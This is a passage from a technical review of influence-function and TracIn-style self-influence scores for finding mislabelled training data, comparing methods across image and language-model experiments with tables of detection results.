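where gₜ is the example's gradient at checkpoint *t*. The identity matrix replaces H⁻¹, and a series of models replaces the final one. The calculation needs one gradient per example per checkpoint and makes no assumption about reaching a minimum.

TracIn also measures something different from the effect of removing an example. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, removing one changes little, because the model still learns the same thing from the other. TracIn still credits each copy with the reductions in loss from its own training steps.

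The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients shrink as training proceeds. If an example's gradient has length 3, 2 and 0.1 at three checkpoints with equal step sizes, the last checkpoint contributes less than 0.1% of the score. In a test on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the score over all steps better than the final checkpoint did. The mislabelled examples ranked near the top can also vary by checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, they included more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one.

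*Scaling Up Influence Functions* timed several estimators on a network with 800,000 parameters trained on a tenth of a collection of handwritten digits:

| Method | Seconds to score the examples |
|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 rounds | 4,900 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 42 |
| TracIn, 1 checkpoint | 5 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.9, after 353 of preparation |

Arnoldi was slower overall than TracIn on this dataset, and would become faster than the ten-checkpoint version only with about nine times as many examples. All four methods detected the mislabelled digits with AUROCs above 0.98.

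### GEX and the shape of the scores

Kim and colleagues argue that all these formulas share a flaw. Each is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies one gradient by another, so self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient components. They report that the gradients of a trained network follow a bell curve centred on zero, and prove that the scores must then have a single-peaked distribution. The true deletion effects could have two peaks, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels, which the formulas would merge into one.

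The proof is sound, but its premise that gradients are normally distributed is doubtful. The researchers projected the gradients onto five random directions, ran a normality test, and took the very low p-values as support. In such tests, a low p-value is usually evidence against normality. The premise also assumes that all gradients follow one distribution, which ignores the difference between mislabelled and other examples that a detector relies on. If mislabelled examples had gradients ten times as long as the rest, the distribution of squared gradient norms in a model with many parameters would have two clear peaks.

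Scores with a single peak can still rank examples well. In the paper's own illustration with handwritten digits, a version of TracIn produced one peak and an AUROC of 0.97.

A stronger reason for their method is that a gradient accurately describes the effect of only very small parameter changes. Suppose a network has fitted a wrong label and gives it log-odds of 7, a probability of 0.999. If a change in the parameters lowers the log-odds by 8, the loss rises by 1.3, while the gradient gives an estimate of 0.007.

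GEX therefore measures real changes in the loss:

1. Continue training from the final parameters θ̂ and save *M* copies of the network, θ₁ to θ_M.
2. Compute the loss on the example with each copy, and subtract the loss with θ̂.
3. Square the differences and average them.

GEX computes self-influence as (1/*M*)Σₘ[L(θₘ) − L(θ̂)]². If the parameters vary at random around θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹, the change in loss that the gradient predicts, g′(θ − θ̂), has a mean square of exactly g′H⁻¹g, which is the original formula. GEX uses the actual change in loss instead of the predicted one, and obtains the parameters θₘ by further training instead of random variation.

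Both replacements are necessary. Random variation with covariance H⁻¹ takes enormous steps along nearly flat directions, which affect the real loss but not the gradient formula. On a toy dataset with ten influential points among many ordinary ones, combining real losses with random variation ranked the ordinary points first, for an AUROC of 0.07. GEX scored 1.0, but the ordinary damped formula scored 0.995 despite its single peak. The toy example therefore supports further training over random variation more strongly than it supports the distortion argument.

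A version of GEX that keeps the saved copies but uses predicted changes instead of real losses did far worse at finding flipped labels in photographs. This is better evidence that the improvement comes from using real losses. GEX needs some extra training but no gradients when it scores the examples, and it works when only the final model is available. It measures how unstable an example's loss is under further training, which differs from the effect of deleting the example.

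### Do the estimates match the effect of removal?

In 2017, Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with the results of retraining a network with 2,616 parameters. The network had not reached a minimum, so they used damping of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the most influence on a chosen test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on networks ranging from small ones to ResNet-50, and on datasets up to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. They also depended on the penalty on large parameters, the approximation to H⁻¹ and the choice of test example.

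Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted the mismatch and looked for its causes. They split the difference between the estimate and retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining normally begins from new random parameters, while the formula describes a small move from the current ones. A network has many equally good solutions, so the two can end in different places.
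- **Proximity.** Damping penalises any move away from the current parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped before a minimum, retraining also reflects the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula extends a rate of change in a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse.

The starting point, proximity and unfinished training accounted for most of the difference on every task. For most networks, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimate is a fairly accurate approximation of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the network changes when one example is given less weight and the network is penalised for moving away from its current parameters and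 its current predictions for all the data.

For squared error, this means replacing every label in the main training objective with the network's own prediction, so the current parameters minimise that objective even if training stopped early. A separate term subtracts a small fraction of the loss on the example under study, calculated with its recorded label.

This justifies the estimate as a measure of local sensitivity, but not as a prediction of what retraining would do. Bae and colleagues maintain that the new quantity can still identify mislabelled examples. That is plausible, since a network that relies on one example for a prediction should lose that prediction when the example is given less weight. Grosse and colleagues, who use the same target, leave open how well it captures the aspects of training they ultimately want to understand.

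In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures used to check the estimates. Yang and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that unstable checking procedures may be more to blame than the networks' complicated loss. Most of this debate concerns influence on test examples. An example's effect on its own loss is usually much larger and may be easier to estimate, so the results do not transfer directly to self-influence.

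### An inaccurate estimate can still rank well

Because the estimates matched the results of retraining so poorly, many researchers judged them instead by how many planted wrong labels they found. But a more accurate estimate can be worse at detecting wrong labels, as with the five points on a line.

Take 100 examples, ten of them mislabelled, and suppose that removing any of the ten has a larger effect than removing any of the other 90. Imagine two estimates:

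| Estimate | Rank correlation with the true effects | AUROC for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the ten above the 90, but orders each group at random | 0.27 on average | 1 |
| Orders each group perfectly, but puts the ten below the 90 | 0.46 | 0 |

The estimate with the higher correlation is useless for detection. Detection only requires mislabelled examples to score higher than correctly labelled ones, but most of the pairs that determine the correlation contain only correctly labelled examples.

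Bias in a self-influence estimate can improve detection, as may have happened when truncated curvature outperformed the exact Hessian on the small network. It hurts detection when it mainly affects one group, for example if a formula underestimates the effect of removing closely fitted examples and most of those are mislabelled. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a score predicts the effect of deleting an example, and a poor match with retraining is only a weak reason not to use the score to find wrong labels.

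### Variation between training runs

Training the same network twice, with the examples in a different random order, gives different scores. *f-INE* (2025) swapped the order of two handwritten images of the digit 1 and found that one of them had much higher influence when training reached it earlier. The researchers then compared the sets of most influential examples from several runs by their Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. Two lists of 100 that share 50 examples have a similarity of 0.33. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all had low similarity between runs.

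Averaging over runs would reduce the variation, but it can hide how the effect varies between runs. *f-INE* describes one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and another whose removal raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but removing the first is better for someone who will retrain once, while removing the second is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best.

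The paper's own method treats influence as a statistical test. During a single training run, it repeatedly measures how well the gradient of a test example lines up with the gradients of a batch that includes the training example in question, and with those of a batch that leaves it out. The score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where α and β are the two error rates of a rule that guesses which kind of batch produced a measurement, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 2. If the rule does no better than chance, μ is 0.

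To compare f-INE with LESS, a relative of TracIn that uses the angle between gradients, the language model Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned three times on instructions that included some biased ones. The standard deviation of each instruction's score across the runs, divided by the absolute value of its mean, was on average 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

Three runs are few, and the measure favours f-INE. f-INE tries many cut-offs for its guessing rule and keeps the largest μ, which pushes its scores away from zero. LESS averages positive and negative values, so its means can be close to zero, and dividing by them can make the ratio very large even if the scores barely change. The planted examples were biased texts, not wrong labels. For someone checking labels, the variation matters only if it moves mislabelled examples in and out of the part of the ranking they inspect.

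### Which layers to use

Gradients for every layer require a lot of computation, so many researchers use only a few layers, most often the last. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* found that this can make detection worse. In a translation model, self-influence from the last three layers of the decoder, which writes the translation, was much worse at detecting shuffled sentences than self-influence from the whole network. But in an image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, adding more layers made detection slightly worse.

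Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared layers for estimating influence in language models. Earlier work had recommended the first layer, which turns words into vectors, on the grounds that gradients from different examples cancel out less there. Vitel and Chhabra added wrong labels to eight language datasets and fine-tuned four models. They scored each training example by its influence on a validation set, using one group of layers at a time. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained the model and measured its accuracy, repeating each test ten times.

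The amount of cancellation in a group of layers barely predicted the accuracy, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. The best layers differed between models:

| Model | Best layers for DataInf | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 18–23, the last group | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 8–15, early to middle | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 4–7, early to middle | 0.64 |

On Mistral, the best layers gave 10–15% higher accuracy than the worst, which was usually the final classification layer. On Llama, no choice of layers or method beat removing examples at random, which won 64% of its comparisons, and many of the mislabelled examples ranked among the most helpful.

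The usual method averages influence scores over layers and validation examples, so a few large values can dominate and opposite signs can cancel. Vitel and Chhabra instead tried a vote that gives points to the training examples ranked lowest by each layer and validation example. This raised DataInf's share of wins on Mistral's first eight layers from 0.69 to 0.84.

These results concern influence on a validation set, and only part of the reasoning applies to self-influence. TracIn, EK-FAC and DataInf all give each layer a self-influence of zero or more, so the layers' contributions cannot cancel, but a layer with large gradients can still dominate the total. Ranking the examples within each layer and summing each example's ranks would prevent this, but it would give uninformative layers the same weight as informative ones.

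## Detection rates on randomly flipped labels

Most of the evidence that self-influence finds wrong labels comes from experiments in which researchers flip some labels at random, train a model and count how many of the flipped examples appear near the top of the self-influence ranking. The test is easy to run, and papers that introduce a new estimator often include a version of it. Detection rates range from little better than chance to more than 90% of the flipped labels, and the experimental set-up explains at least as much of that range as the choice of score.

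### The flipped-label test

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Take a dataset whose labels are mostly right.
2. Pick a share of the examples at random, usually 10% or 20%, change their labels and keep a list of the changes.
3. Train a model on the corrupted data.
4. Compute the self-influence of every training example and rank the examples from highest to lowest.
5. Check the ranking against the list, using top-fraction recall or AUROC.

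With the list of flipped labels, researchers can evaluate a ranking of 50,000 photographs without looking at any of them. But this method counts the dataset's original errors as correct labels. If 1.5% of ImageNet's labels were already wrong, a test on 50,000 of its images with 10% of the labels flipped would contain 5,000 planted errors and nearly 700 original ones. A detector would score lower for ranking those original errors near the top.

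### From spam to photographs

Koh and Liang ran the test on 4,147 emails from the Enron collection. They flipped 10% of the spam-or-not labels and trained a logistic regression on the words in the emails. They simulated an inspector who checks emails in ranked order and corrects any flipped labels, and measured the share of flips found and the resulting model's accuracy on new emails. Over 40 repeats with different flips, ranking by self-influence did better than ranking by training loss or checking emails in random order.

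In a logistic regression, self-influence and loss both depend on π, the probability of the recorded label, but self-influence also includes a squared distance, so any advantage it has over loss must come from that distance. The distance probably helps because emails vary widely in length and vocabulary. A mislabelled email full of rare words pulls the model towards its wrong label, which lowers its loss, and the distance factor partly offsets this.

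*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, the TracIn paper, applied the test to deep networks in 2020. The researchers trained a model on the correct data, then replaced 10% of the labels with the wrong class that this model scored highest for each example, so the new labels were not random. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20% of the ranking. Influence functions found less than 50%, as did representer points, a method that writes each prediction as a weighted sum of training examples. TracIn also came first on MNIST, a handwritten digit dataset.

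TracIn may have done better because it added up scores from nine checkpoints, while the other two methods used only the finished model. The gradients themselves may have contributed little. The CIFAR-10 test used only the last layer, where each checkpoint's contribution is proportional to the squared prediction error times the squared length of the feature vector. With ten classes, the squared error is always between 1.11 and 2 times (1 − π)², where π is the probability the model gives to the example's label. At any one checkpoint, the ranking can therefore differ from a ranking by loss only because of that small range and the length of the feature vector. The paper's main comparison does not include a ranking by average loss at the same nine checkpoints, which would have shown whether the gradients helped.

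### Results from 2025

Five papers from 2025 contain newer versions of the test.

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced Diff-In in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*. The method estimates how the effect of leaving out an example changes from one training step to the next, and adds up these changes over a few checkpoints. They corrupted 20% of the labels in three image collections. They also replaced 20% of the answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with other numbers, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on the altered set. They call their measure precision but define it as the share of all wrong labels found, which is recall.

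*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) kept existing scores but gave each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own weight. The researchers learned the weights from 1,000 extra images by choosing values that made the highest scores stand out from the rest. The method had no information about which labels were wrong.

For each example, *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) starts from the model's prediction after partly unlearning that example, moves the label step by step to the recorded one, and adds up the effects.

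Of the other two papers, *f-INE* tested its statistical version of influence on MNIST, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) computed scores on untrained models.

| Study | Data (examples ranked) | Model | Labels changed | Measure | Results | Plain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (50,000) | ResNet-18 | 20% | Top-20% recall | Diff-In 91.4%, DVE-INF 81.3%, GEX 80.0%, TracIn 79.5%, influence functions 42.2% | 28.7% |
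| Tan and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet (100,000) | ResNet-18 | 20% | Top-20% recall | Diff-In 88.2%, DVE-INF 82.0%, TracIn 76.3%, GEX 72.7%, influence functions 21.1% | 21.2% |
| Tan and colleagues | ImageNet-1K (over 1 million) | ResNet-50 | 20% | Top-20% recall | Diff-In 53.6%, TracIn 46.4%, DVE-INF 44.8%, GEX 23.1%, influence functions 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Tan and colleagues | GSM8K (several thousand) | Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | Top-20% recall | Diff-In 86.1%, DVE-INF 80.1%, TracIn 78.4%, GEX 77.2%, influence functions 67.2% | 28.4% |
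| Li and colleagues | Part of ImageNet (50,000) | ResNet-18 | 10% | AUROC | TRAK 0.597, or 0.677 with learned weights; TracIn 0.544, or 0.615 with them | Not compared |
| Li and colleagues | Part of ImageNet (50,000) | ViT-B/16 | 10% | AUROC | TRAK 0.801, or 0.835 with learned weights; TracIn 0.713, or 0.836 with them | Not compared |
| Yang and colleagues | MNIST (1,000) | Four-layer network | 10% | AUROC | Integrated Influence 0.885, influence functions 0.869, TRAK 0.866, TracIn 0.853 | Not compared |
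| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (1,000) | ResNet-9 | 10% | AUROC | Integrated Influence 0.736, TRAK 0.728, TracIn 0.677 | Not compared |
| *f-INE* | MNIST | Network with a hidden layer of 500 units | 20% | Average recall | f-INE ahead of TracIn by 0.05%, influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85% | Not compared |
| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST, and CIFAR-10 cats and dogs (1,000 each) | Three untrained models | 10% | AUROC | Above 0.5 for TRAK, TracIn and influence functions; near 0.5 for representer points | Not compared |

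DVE-INF is another method that follows an example's effect through training. The Diff-In results are for self-influence. A version that measured influence on separate validation data found fewer wrong labels in all four datasets.

Diff-In needs only a few checkpoints. On GSM8K, its recall, apparently measured in the top 30% of the ranking, was 91.9% with three checkpoints and 92.2% with 50.

### Plain loss as a comparison

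Training already produces the predictions needed to compute each example's loss. If ranking examples by loss finds as many wrong labels as ranking them by self-influence, computing gradients and curvature does not improve detection. Only one of the five papers reports a ranking by loss beside its detection results. The AUROC of 0.970 for leverage on gradients has no such comparison.

Only one of the papers includes the loss, and it does very badly there. Checking a random 20% of the examples would find about 20% of the wrong labels, and checking the 20% with the highest loss found between 19.5% and 28.7%. There are two reasons to be cautious about this result on the image datasets.

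The comparison between Diff-In and the loss mixes two differences, the use of gradients and the use of earlier checkpoints. Tan and colleagues contrast the loss with methods that follow the training process, which suggests that they took it from the final model. Influence functions, which also use the final model, were no better than the loss on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-1K. The final model may have been a poor choice for detecting wrong labels, since a network that has learned them has a low loss on them too. Averaging the loss over Diff-In's checkpoints would separate the benefit of gradients from the benefit of looking earlier in training.

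The other reason is that recall rises erratically down the ranking. On CIFAR-100, the recall of the loss was 28.7% in the top 20% of the ranking, 49.5% in the top 30%, 53.2% in the top 40% and 69.1% in the top 50%. Wrong labels therefore made up 42% of the third tenth of the ranking, 7% of the fourth and 32% of the fifth. Each tenth holds 5,000 images and the figures are averages of five runs, so chance cannot explain such swings. The share of wrong labels should fall with each successive tenth if the score is useful, or stay near 20% throughout if it is useless.

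The GSM8K result is better evidence for self-influence. Influence functions, DataInf and EK-FAC ranked between 67% and 69% of the wrong answers in their top 20%, while the loss ranked 28% there. These three methods use only the final model, so earlier checkpoints cannot explain the gap. Together with the spam experiment, this result suggests that gradients can contain useful information that the loss does not, although neither result shows how often they do.

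### Why the figures do not fit in one league table

TracIn placed about 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20% of its ranking both on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and on CIFAR-100 in the Diff-In paper. The CIFAR-100 result is much better because it produces fewer false alarms, even though the task has ten times as many classes. In each case an inspector would check 10,000 photographs. On CIFAR-10, where 10% of the labels were wrong, up to 6,000 of those checks would be false alarms, or 13% of all the correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-100, where 20% were wrong, only about 2,050 would be, or 5%.

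Recall at a fixed cutoff cannot be converted into AUROC either. If 10% of labels are wrong and a detector ranks 80% of them in the top 20% of examples, its AUROC can be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on how it orders examples within the top 20% and within the rest.

The type of network can affect AUROC more than the learned weights being tested. On the same number of ImageNet photographs, switching from ResNet-18 to ViT-B/16 raised the AUROC of TracIn by 0.17 and that of TRAK by 0.20. The learned weights raised AUROC by between 0.03 and 0.12.

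The ranking of the methods varies between studies. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues found influence functions slightly ahead of TRAK, with TracIn last. *f-INE* also used MNIST but found TracIn well ahead of TRAK, with influence functions in between. The two studies used different networks and different proportions of wrong labels, and either could have affected the ranking.

The same name can also refer to different calculations. The 2020 test of TracIn on CIFAR-10 used nine checkpoints, Zhang and colleagues used one, and Li and colleagues describe a common simplified form with no sum over checkpoints, which may partly explain why TracIn scored only 0.544 on ResNet-18. Li and colleagues also rank examples by "normalized self-influence", and the effect of normalisation depends on the divisor. Dividing TracIn's one-checkpoint score, |g|², by |g| leaves the ranking unchanged, but dividing it by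 |g|² gives every example a score of 1.

Detection also depends on how long the model trained. In the 2020 experiment, the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.6% accuracy on the corrupted training labels, so it must have learned at least 96% of the wrong ones. The MNIST network reached only about 90%. Wrong labels are therefore much harder to detect with a score from the final checkpoint on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

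The papers also differ in how they change labels. Tan and colleagues chose the examples at random, but they cite the TracIn paper, among others, for how they changed the labels. If they followed its method, they gave each example its most plausible wrong class rather than a random one.

Each paper that introduces a method reports that its own did best. The inventors of a method know which settings suit it and may put less effort into tuning its rivals, whose results can depend heavily on choices such as the damping. Yang and colleagues reduced one source of unfairness by taking all three rival methods from the same software library. A comparison is most convincing when someone with no stake in any of the methods tunes them all with equal care, on the same model and the same flipped labels.

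### When all the methods come close

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they tested had similar AUROCs. On MNIST, the four results lie between 0.853 and 0.885. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Influence beat TRAK by 0.008, which is equivalent to moving each wrong label up past about seven correct ones in a ranking of 1,000 examples.

The test was too small to settle such differences. With 100 wrong labels among 1,000 examples, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise, because the same difficult cases affect both scores, but a lead of 0.008 is still weak evidence that one method is better.

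The similarity may also be real. All these scores depend on the model's error on the example, and a random flip usually makes that error much larger, so how a method handles curvature would have little effect on the ranking. If so, the plain loss should have detected nearly as many flipped labels, and including it in the comparison would have been an easy test.

The methods ranked differently when Yang and colleagues tested how well they predict the effects of training data. In this test, also on MNIST, the researchers trained 5,000 models on random subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the order of the models' losses on test images. The rank correlation was 0.164 for Integrated Influence, 0.138 for TracIn, 0.112 for TRAK and 0.104 for influence functions. Compared with the ranking for finding flips, TracIn moved from last to second and influence functions from second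 to last.

The experiments with learned weights show a similar mismatch. On ResNet-18, the weights raised TracIn's rank correlation in the same kind of test from 0.11 to 0.24, but raised its AUROC for wrong labels only from 0.54 to 0.61. On ViT-B/16 without the weights, TracIn had a lower correlation (0.10) but a higher AUROC (0.71).

### Scores from untrained models

Zhang and colleagues computed scores on models with random starting parameters, using a logistic regression and a small network for MNIST, and a ResNet-9 for photographs of cats and dogs. They report that TRAK, TracIn and influence functions all exceeded an AUROC of 0.5, and that TRAK improved when they averaged it over more random models. Their explanation is that even before training, a gradient points in a direction that changes the loss.

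These scores are computed before any training, so they cannot measure how much a trained model depends on an example. TRAK can still use the labels, because with ten classes its leverage factor can be high when an example's features differ from those of other examples with the same label. In a logistic regression the features are the pixels, so this comparison requires no training.

The explanation does not work for the cat and dog photographs, because with only two classes TRAK's leverage is the same under either label. A result clearly above 0.5 there would need another explanation.

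TracIn's self-influence does not detect flipped labels before training either, because it uses only the example's own gradient. An untrained model's outputs have no connection to particular classes. The gradient's average length over random starting parameters is therefore the same for a wrong label as for the right one, and the AUROC should average 0.5. The same argument applies to influence functions in a logistic regression, where H contains no labels. A single experiment can still give an AUROC above 0.5 by chance. With 100 flips among 1,000 examples, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.03. Zhang and colleagues show their results in a chart without listing the values, so it is hard to tell which of them exceed 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

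Even a real improvement on chance may be small in practice. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the scores of right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.6, an inspector who checks the top 20% of the ranking finds about 30% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% by checking at random. That could still be useful for a first pass over the data before training a model.

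## When the model has already fitted the wrong labels

Self-influence can reveal a wrong label only while the trained model still predicts a different one. A large network trained for long enough predicts almost every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. The ranking then depends on the small differences that remain between the network's predictions and the labels.

### How fitting shrinks the gradient

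The factor 1 − π in the gradient, mentioned earlier, comes from a short calculation. With *f*ᶜ and *q*ᶜ again standing for the output and the probability for class *c*, and π for the probability of the recorded class *y*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − π)∇*f*ʸ + Σ*q*ᶜ∇*f*ᶜ

where the sum runs over the other classes. Their probabilities add up to 1 − π, so each one equals (1 − π)*r*ᶜ, where *r*ᶜ is that class's share of the remainder. This gives

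∇L = −(1 − π)v, with v = ∇*f*ʸ − Σ*r*ᶜ∇*f*ᶜ

The vector v is the direction that raises the output for the recorded class fastest relative to its rivals. It does not have to shrink as π approaches 1, but the factor in front of it does:

| π | Loss | Factor in the gradient norm | Factor in self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
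| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Self-influence is less reliable at ranking mislabelled examples above correctly labelled ones when the model gives wrong labels nearly the same probability as right ones. In the earlier example, with π at 0.05 for a wrong label and 0.95 for a right one, self-influence was 361 times as high for the wrong label. If further training raises these probabilities to 0.998 and 0.999, the wrong label's factor is only four times as large. A correctly labelled example then ranks higher if its v is more than twice as long as the mislabelled example's.

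### Right labels first, wrong labels later

Networks usually fit most of the right labels before the wrong ones. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the group that devised the label-swap score described below, gives one reason. Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. Averaging preserves the components that many examples share and largely cancels those specific to single examples, which shrink to about one eleventh of their size in a batch of 128. The model therefore learns common patterns first, and later reduces the remaining loss through features that only a few examples have.

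*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes two similar stages in theory and tests them on CIFAR-10. At first, the network predicted fewer and fewer of the wrong labels, presumably because it was learning the true classes. Later it predicted more of them, until it predicted them all. The best time to look for wrong labels should be around when the network predicts the fewest of them.

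### Twenty-two tests on fitted image models

Li and colleagues measured how much of the signal remains after a model has fitted the wrong labels. They trained two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ViT-S (a small vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network), on each of 11 sets of noisy labels, giving 22 settings. Some of the labels came from human annotators or web searches, and others had random errors added. Training lasted 40 epochs (passes over the training set) in most settings and 80 on the smallest dataset. By the end, the models predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

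The researchers ranked 5,000 training examples by each score and averaged the results over five training runs. The means over all 22 settings were:

| Score | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | Final model | 0.827 |
| Gradient norm | Final model | 0.830 |
| Loss | Final model | 0.838 |
| TracIn | Five checkpoints | 0.935 |
| Label-swap score | Final model | 0.949 |

The label-swap score, the paper's own method, had the highest AUROC in all 22 settings among scores that used only the final model, but its lead over TracIn was small enough to be due to chance.

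Self-influence beat the plain loss in only two of the 22 settings, and by less than 0.01, so computing gradients for the final model had no real benefit here. In the experiment on school mathematics problems, by contrast, self-influence did far better than loss, even though both used the final model.

The results for ViT-S show how much depends on the noise and on the checkpoint:

| Labels | Self-influence, final model | TracIn, five checkpoints | Loss after two epochs | Label-swap, final model |
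|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random errors | 0.912 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random errors | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.932 | 0.912 |

On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, about 29,900 of the 50,000 labels are right. An AUROC of 0.747 means that roughly 7,600 of these correctly labelled examples rank as more suspect than a typical mislabelled one. When examples are ranked by their loss after two epochs instead, about 600 do.

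That early loss needs no gradients and only one saved copy of the model. It beat TracIn in seven of the eight settings for which the paper reports both, and fell short by 0.001 in the eighth. Much of TracIn's advantage over self-influence in the final model may therefore come from using earlier checkpoints. The paper does not report self-influence after two epochs, so we can't tell from it whether gradients add anything at that stage.

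Some of the signal remains after the model has fitted the wrong labels. With 20% random errors, self-influence in the final model reached 0.912 on CIFAR-10 and 0.947 on CIFAR-100. Even when the model predicts a wrong label, it can give that label a slightly lower probability than it gives most correct ones.

The type of network may also matter. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compared networks with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch. After training, mislabelled examples had clearly larger gradient norms than correctly labelled ones in the networks with batch normalisation, but were harder to distinguish in the others. However, batch normalisation does not reliably make mislabelled examples easy to detect. Li and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, and self-influence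 computed from the final version of the network reached only 0.693 on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and 0.684 on CIFAR-100N.

### The inverse Hessian remains untested

In these experiments, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient in selected layers, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint. This measure leaves out the inverse Hessian, so the results do not show how g′H⁻¹g would perform on a fitted model.

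The full formula becomes (1 − π)²v′H⁻¹v, which still contains the shrinking factor. But H⁻¹ raises the score if few other examples have gradients in the direction of v, so a wrong label that the model has fitted through unusual features could stand out.

Damping may remove that benefit. The Gauss–Newton matrix, the usual substitute for H, also shrinks in a fitted classifier, because it contains factors such as *q*(1 − *q*) that approach zero as predictions become certain. If the curvature in some direction falls from 0.25 to 0.001 during training, a damping value of 0.01 goes from 4% of the curvature to ten times the curvature. The ranking then moves towards the ranking by gradient norm, which did poorly in these tests. Testing several damping values on fitted models would show which effect is stronger.

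### Removing the size of the gradient

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes an earlier response to small gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd used the term "low-loss penalty" for the tendency of confidently predicted training examples to look uninfluential. They rescaled every gradient to length 1, which cancels the factor 1 − π.

Normalising the gradients works for measuring the influence of one example on another, but it gives every example the same self-influence. So a normalised gradient has to be compared with the gradients of other examples.

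The label-swap score compares it with class averages:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example with its recorded label. For ViT-S, this covers about 3 million parameters in the last four blocks of layers, excluding the classification layer.
2. Take the absolute value of every entry and divide by their sum. The result is the example's gradient pattern, which records how its gradient is spread over the parameters.
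3. Average the patterns of all the examples with the same recorded label, leaving out the example under examination.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between the example's pattern and each class average. The margin is the similarity to the recorded class minus the highest similarity to any other class.
5. Replace the recorded label with that closest other class, compute the gradient again, and find the margin for the new label.
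6. Subtract the first margin from the second. If the difference is positive, flag the example and propose the new label as a correction.

Two photographs with invented similarities show the last three steps:

| Photograph | Label used | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "dog" | Dog | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | Cat | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
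| Dog labelled "dog" | Dog | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Dog labelled "dog" | Cat | 0.63 | 0.61 | −0.02 |

The cat scores 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, so the method flags it and proposes "cat". The dog scores −0.27 and keeps its label. The first margin alone would not have flagged the cat, because that margin is slightly positive.

In the paper's explanation, a layer's gradient combines the values that enter the layer with the error that training sends back to it. The incoming values depend on what the picture shows, and the pattern of errors depends on the label. The gradient for a cat labelled "dog" pairs a cat's values with a dog's errors, so it matches neither class well. Changing the label to "cat" makes the values and errors consistent. Fitting the wrong label shrinks the errors, but the division in step 2 removes the effect of their size.

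Tests on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels support this explanation. The full method had an AUROC of 0.965, which fell to 0.784 without the division and to 0.765 with the signs left in. Using only the first margin gave 0.960, so the second gradient hardly changes the ranking. It mainly improves the cut-off, raising the share of wrong labels flagged from 64% to 72%, with a precision of about 97%. Flagging every example whose label differs from the model's prediction would have caught 1% of the wrong labels.

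### Fitting also changes the features

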